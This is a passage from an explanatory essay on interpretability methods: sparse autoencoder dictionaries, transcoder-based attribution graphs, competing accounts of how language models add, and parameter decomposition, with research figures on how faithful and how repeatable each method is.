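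Many of the unshared features have clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Two dictionaries can carry the same information with different features, just as two sets of axes can describe the same plane. But a circuit is a list of particular features and the connections between them. If 42% of features are shared and the shared ones are spread evenly, only about 18% (0.42²) of the feature pairs that an edge could join exist in both dictionaries. The real overlap between two circuits could be higher, because the most frequently active features tend to be shared.

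### Features that split and combine

The size of the dictionary also matters. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a list of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They compared eight autoencoders trained on the same site in GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and two trained on Gemma 2 2B.

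One test of completeness adds features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If a feature improves the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary was missing something. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already has overlapping features, which the new one has to replace. In GPT-2, a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary was a good sign that a feature was new. By that measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary had no counterpart in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

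Other features in the larger dictionaries were narrower versions of a single earlier feature, or combinations of several. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. It can also have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one. Training for sparsity favours the nine-feature dictionary because it uses fewer features at a time.

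Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions d of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein was split into features for science, famous people and Germany, among others. GPT-4o-mini matched these parts to the right original description out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the original features aren't fully reducible to these parts.

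For a circuit that responds to blue squares, one dictionary gives two components, "blue" and "square", and the other gives one, "blue square". The choice of dictionary also changes what an ablation does, since removing "blue" interferes with blue circles too, while removing "blue square" does not. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. That is reasonable for prediction or control, but it means a circuit of features is unique only relative to one trained dictionary.

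A dictionary can also hide a component's role on some inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a feature for words that start with S that doesn't respond to "short", because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. A researcher who tests the general feature on that word will wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the first letter.

### Attribution graphs

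An autoencoder describes activations but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts its output through a sparse set of features, so it can replace the layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature helps predict the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Researchers can replace all the MLP layers with transcoders to get a replacement model, then graph how its features affect one another on a given prompt.

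The method starts with a run of the original model. The researcher saves two things from it, the attention patterns (how much each position attends to each other one) and the scaling factors from layer normalisation, and holds both fixed. Wherever a transcoder's output differs from the real layer's, the researcher adds the difference back as an error node. With the attention and scaling fixed, the total input to a feature is a simple sum. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out, the edge from a source s to a target t is

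A = aₛ × wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ is the weight of the connection on that prompt. If a source has activation 2 and the weight is 1.5, it contributes 3 to the target. The researcher then removes the weakest edges so that the graph is small enough to read.

This model matches the original exactly, but only on the prompt it was built for, because the error nodes are specific to that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes. The match is no evidence for the features, since a transcoder with random weights would also produce it, with larger error nodes. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a full replacement of an 18-layer model without error nodes gave the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of the prompts. If error nodes supply a large part of a feature's input, the graph doesn't explain that part.

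A graph with fixed attention patterns also can't explain why a head attends where it does. For the store sentence, it can show that a head copied "Mary" to the output, but not why the head attended to "Mary" rather than "John", which is most of what Wang and colleagues' circuit explains.

Bushnaq and colleagues, who draw similar graphs with parameter components, add that nobody can compute a model's output from such a graph alone. The graph records how much one part influenced another on one prompt, not how that influence would change with the input. Two different algorithms would produce the same graph if their parts influenced one another by the same amounts on that prompt.

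### The right output by another route

A replacement model can also be accurate and still work differently from the original. Suppose an MLP layer receives a signal x₁ for "blue" and a signal x₂ for "square", each 0 or 1, and outputs max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂). A transcoder could learn

2max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁).

The two formulas agree on all four inputs. For a blue square, the original uses two neurons, but the transcoder uses only its first feature, so training for sparsity favours the transcoder's formula. The graph would then show a component for "blue square" that the network doesn't have. The error nodes wouldn't reveal this, because the errors are zero. An intervention that sets both signals to ½ would reveal it, since the original outputs 1 and the transcoder outputs 0.

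Bushnaq and colleagues found signs of something like this in their language model. They trained transcoders for all the MLP layers to match the model's output probabilities. During training, some received the original activations, while others received activations that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. If each had learned what its layer does, it should have worked about equally well either way.

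| Input during training | Increase in loss, same kind of input | Increase in loss, other kind of input |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | As low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Activations with earlier errors | As low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |

The transcoders in the second row had evidently learned to correct one another's errors as well as to imitate the layers. Others, trained one layer at a time, raised the loss by only 0.13 to 0.19 when they replaced a single layer, but by 0.56 to 0.99 when they replaced all four. Training on the final output makes transcoders more likely to correct one another's errors, because it rewards any computation that produces the right answer. Most transcoders are trained to reproduce each layer's activations instead of the final output, so these figures may not apply to them.

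One could test uniqueness directly by training several replacement models with different seeds, drawing each model's graph for the same prompt, and intervening on the original model to check the edges where the graphs differ.

### Three accounts of addition

An explanation of how a language model adds can depend heavily on which components it uses. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) explains addition using neurons that each follow a simple rule. For example, one neuron in layer 30 responds when the answer is between 4 and 6 or matches the pattern "005", and it most strongly promotes the tokens "5", "005" and "05". On this account, the model adds by combining many such rules, a "bag of heuristics".

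*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) instead works with directions in the residual stream. It finds that models represent a number as a point on a helix, a spring-shaped curve. The distance along the helix gives the number's rough size, and the number's position on a circle gives a remainder, such as the last digit if the circle repeats every ten numbers. On this account, MLP layers 14 to 18 combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b, and layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn the combined helix into an answer. At some layers, a helix for a + b with nine parameters fitted the activations better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

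Researchers at Anthropic gave a third account in 2025, using transcoder features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum and another computes its last digit.

These accounts overlap more than their names suggest, since all of them contain something that tracks the answer's rough size and something that tracks its digits. A neuron can also follow a simple rule because it reads a helix. If its input is largest when the answer's position on a ten-number circle is 5, it will respond to 5, 15, 25 and so on, and a researcher studying neurons would record the rule "the answer ends in 5". The heuristics could therefore be how the later layers read the helix. The example neuron in layer 30 doesn't confirm this, because it lies outside the layers that the helix account covers. Confirming it would require testing both descriptions on the same neurons in one model.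 Outside researchers can't do that with Claude 3.5 Haiku, because its weights aren't public.

The accounts could still conflict over how the model forms the sum. The helix paper takes the helix for a + b as compelling evidence for the clock algorithm, which adds angles. But the helix shows only that the model has computed the sum, not how it did so. The clock and the pizza both produced an output that depended on the angle of a + b, and a large set of rules about pairs of digits could too. One way to tell angle addition from separate rules is to rotate the representation of a by the angle that stands for adding 3. The answer should rise by 3 for every b if the model adds angles, but only for some values of b if it relies on separate rules for particular ranges and digits.

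### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition is meant to make the list less arbitrary by dividing the network's own weights instead of training a replacement. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that training writes mechanisms into the weights, so the weights are a natural place to look for them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that recovered the known mechanisms in several toy networks, including one that spread a representation over more than one layer.

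The 2026 method of Bushnaq and colleagues splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, called components. Each component reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction to the output. A second network learns which components matter for each token. Training favours decompositions in which few components matter at once and the rest can be removed, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.

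This last requirement excludes some false explanations, such as a decomposition with a separate component for every training input. That decomposition would reproduce every output without explaining anything, but it fails the requirement because leaving the other inputs' components on would make the output wrong. In the six-component XOR network, v₁ to v₅ would count as important under this requirement, just as they did when the components were patched separately.

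But the requirement doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Suppose again that a behaviour needs component *a* and either *b* or *c*. If the method marks *a* and *b* as important, the behaviour survives whether *c* is removed or kept. The method could also have marked *a* and *c*, which meets the requirement with the same number of components.

In the 67-million-parameter model, the method found about 10,000 components in use, with an average of 205 mattering for each token. Keeping only the components with any estimated importance raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The requirement that unimportant components can be removed without changing the output also held only roughly. When an optimiser searched for the most harmful way to remove supposedly unimportant components, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after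 20 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such a search is desirable, because the search can exploit faint interference from parts the model is barely using, but they expect much better results are possible.

The number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the method was allowed anywhere from half to four times the usual number, whereas transcoders used nearly all the features they were given. That is good evidence against endless splitting, but it doesn't show that the method finds the same components each time. Only 2.7% of the components in the smallest version had more than one close match in the largest, compared with 57% of the features in a small transcoder. But the components of different versions weren't very similar in general, so many may have had no close match at all.

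Bushnaq and colleagues also compared runs with different seeds. For each part in one run, they found the most similar part in another and averaged the similarities.

| Parts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Transcoder features, trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder features, trained the same way | 0.61 |
| Transcoder features, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
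| Cross-layer transcoder features, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| Directions that parameter components read | 0.52 |
| Directions that parameter components write | 0.48 |
| Whole parameter components | 0.28 |

The figure for whole components is low partly because each component's similarity is the product of the similarities of its two directions. It is still far above the 0.01 for components before training, but parameter components were clearly less repeatable than transcoders trained in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be a range of equally good sets rather than a single correct one, and they prioritize faithfulness over agreement between seeds. That is sensible, but it means giving up the hope of identifying the real parts from the weights alone.

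Success in toy networks doesn't show that decomposition will work in larger models. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the work by looking only for components that process a chosen set of inputs, but notes that frontier models have no known mechanism to check the results against. The InterpBench transformers would be a useful intermediate test because researchers know which circuit they planted in each one. If decompositions with different seeds all recovered that circuit, researchers would have more reason to trust the method on models whose circuits are unknown. If the decompositions recovered different faithful circuits, interventions could show whether the network contains rival circuits or the method has divided one mechanism in several ways.
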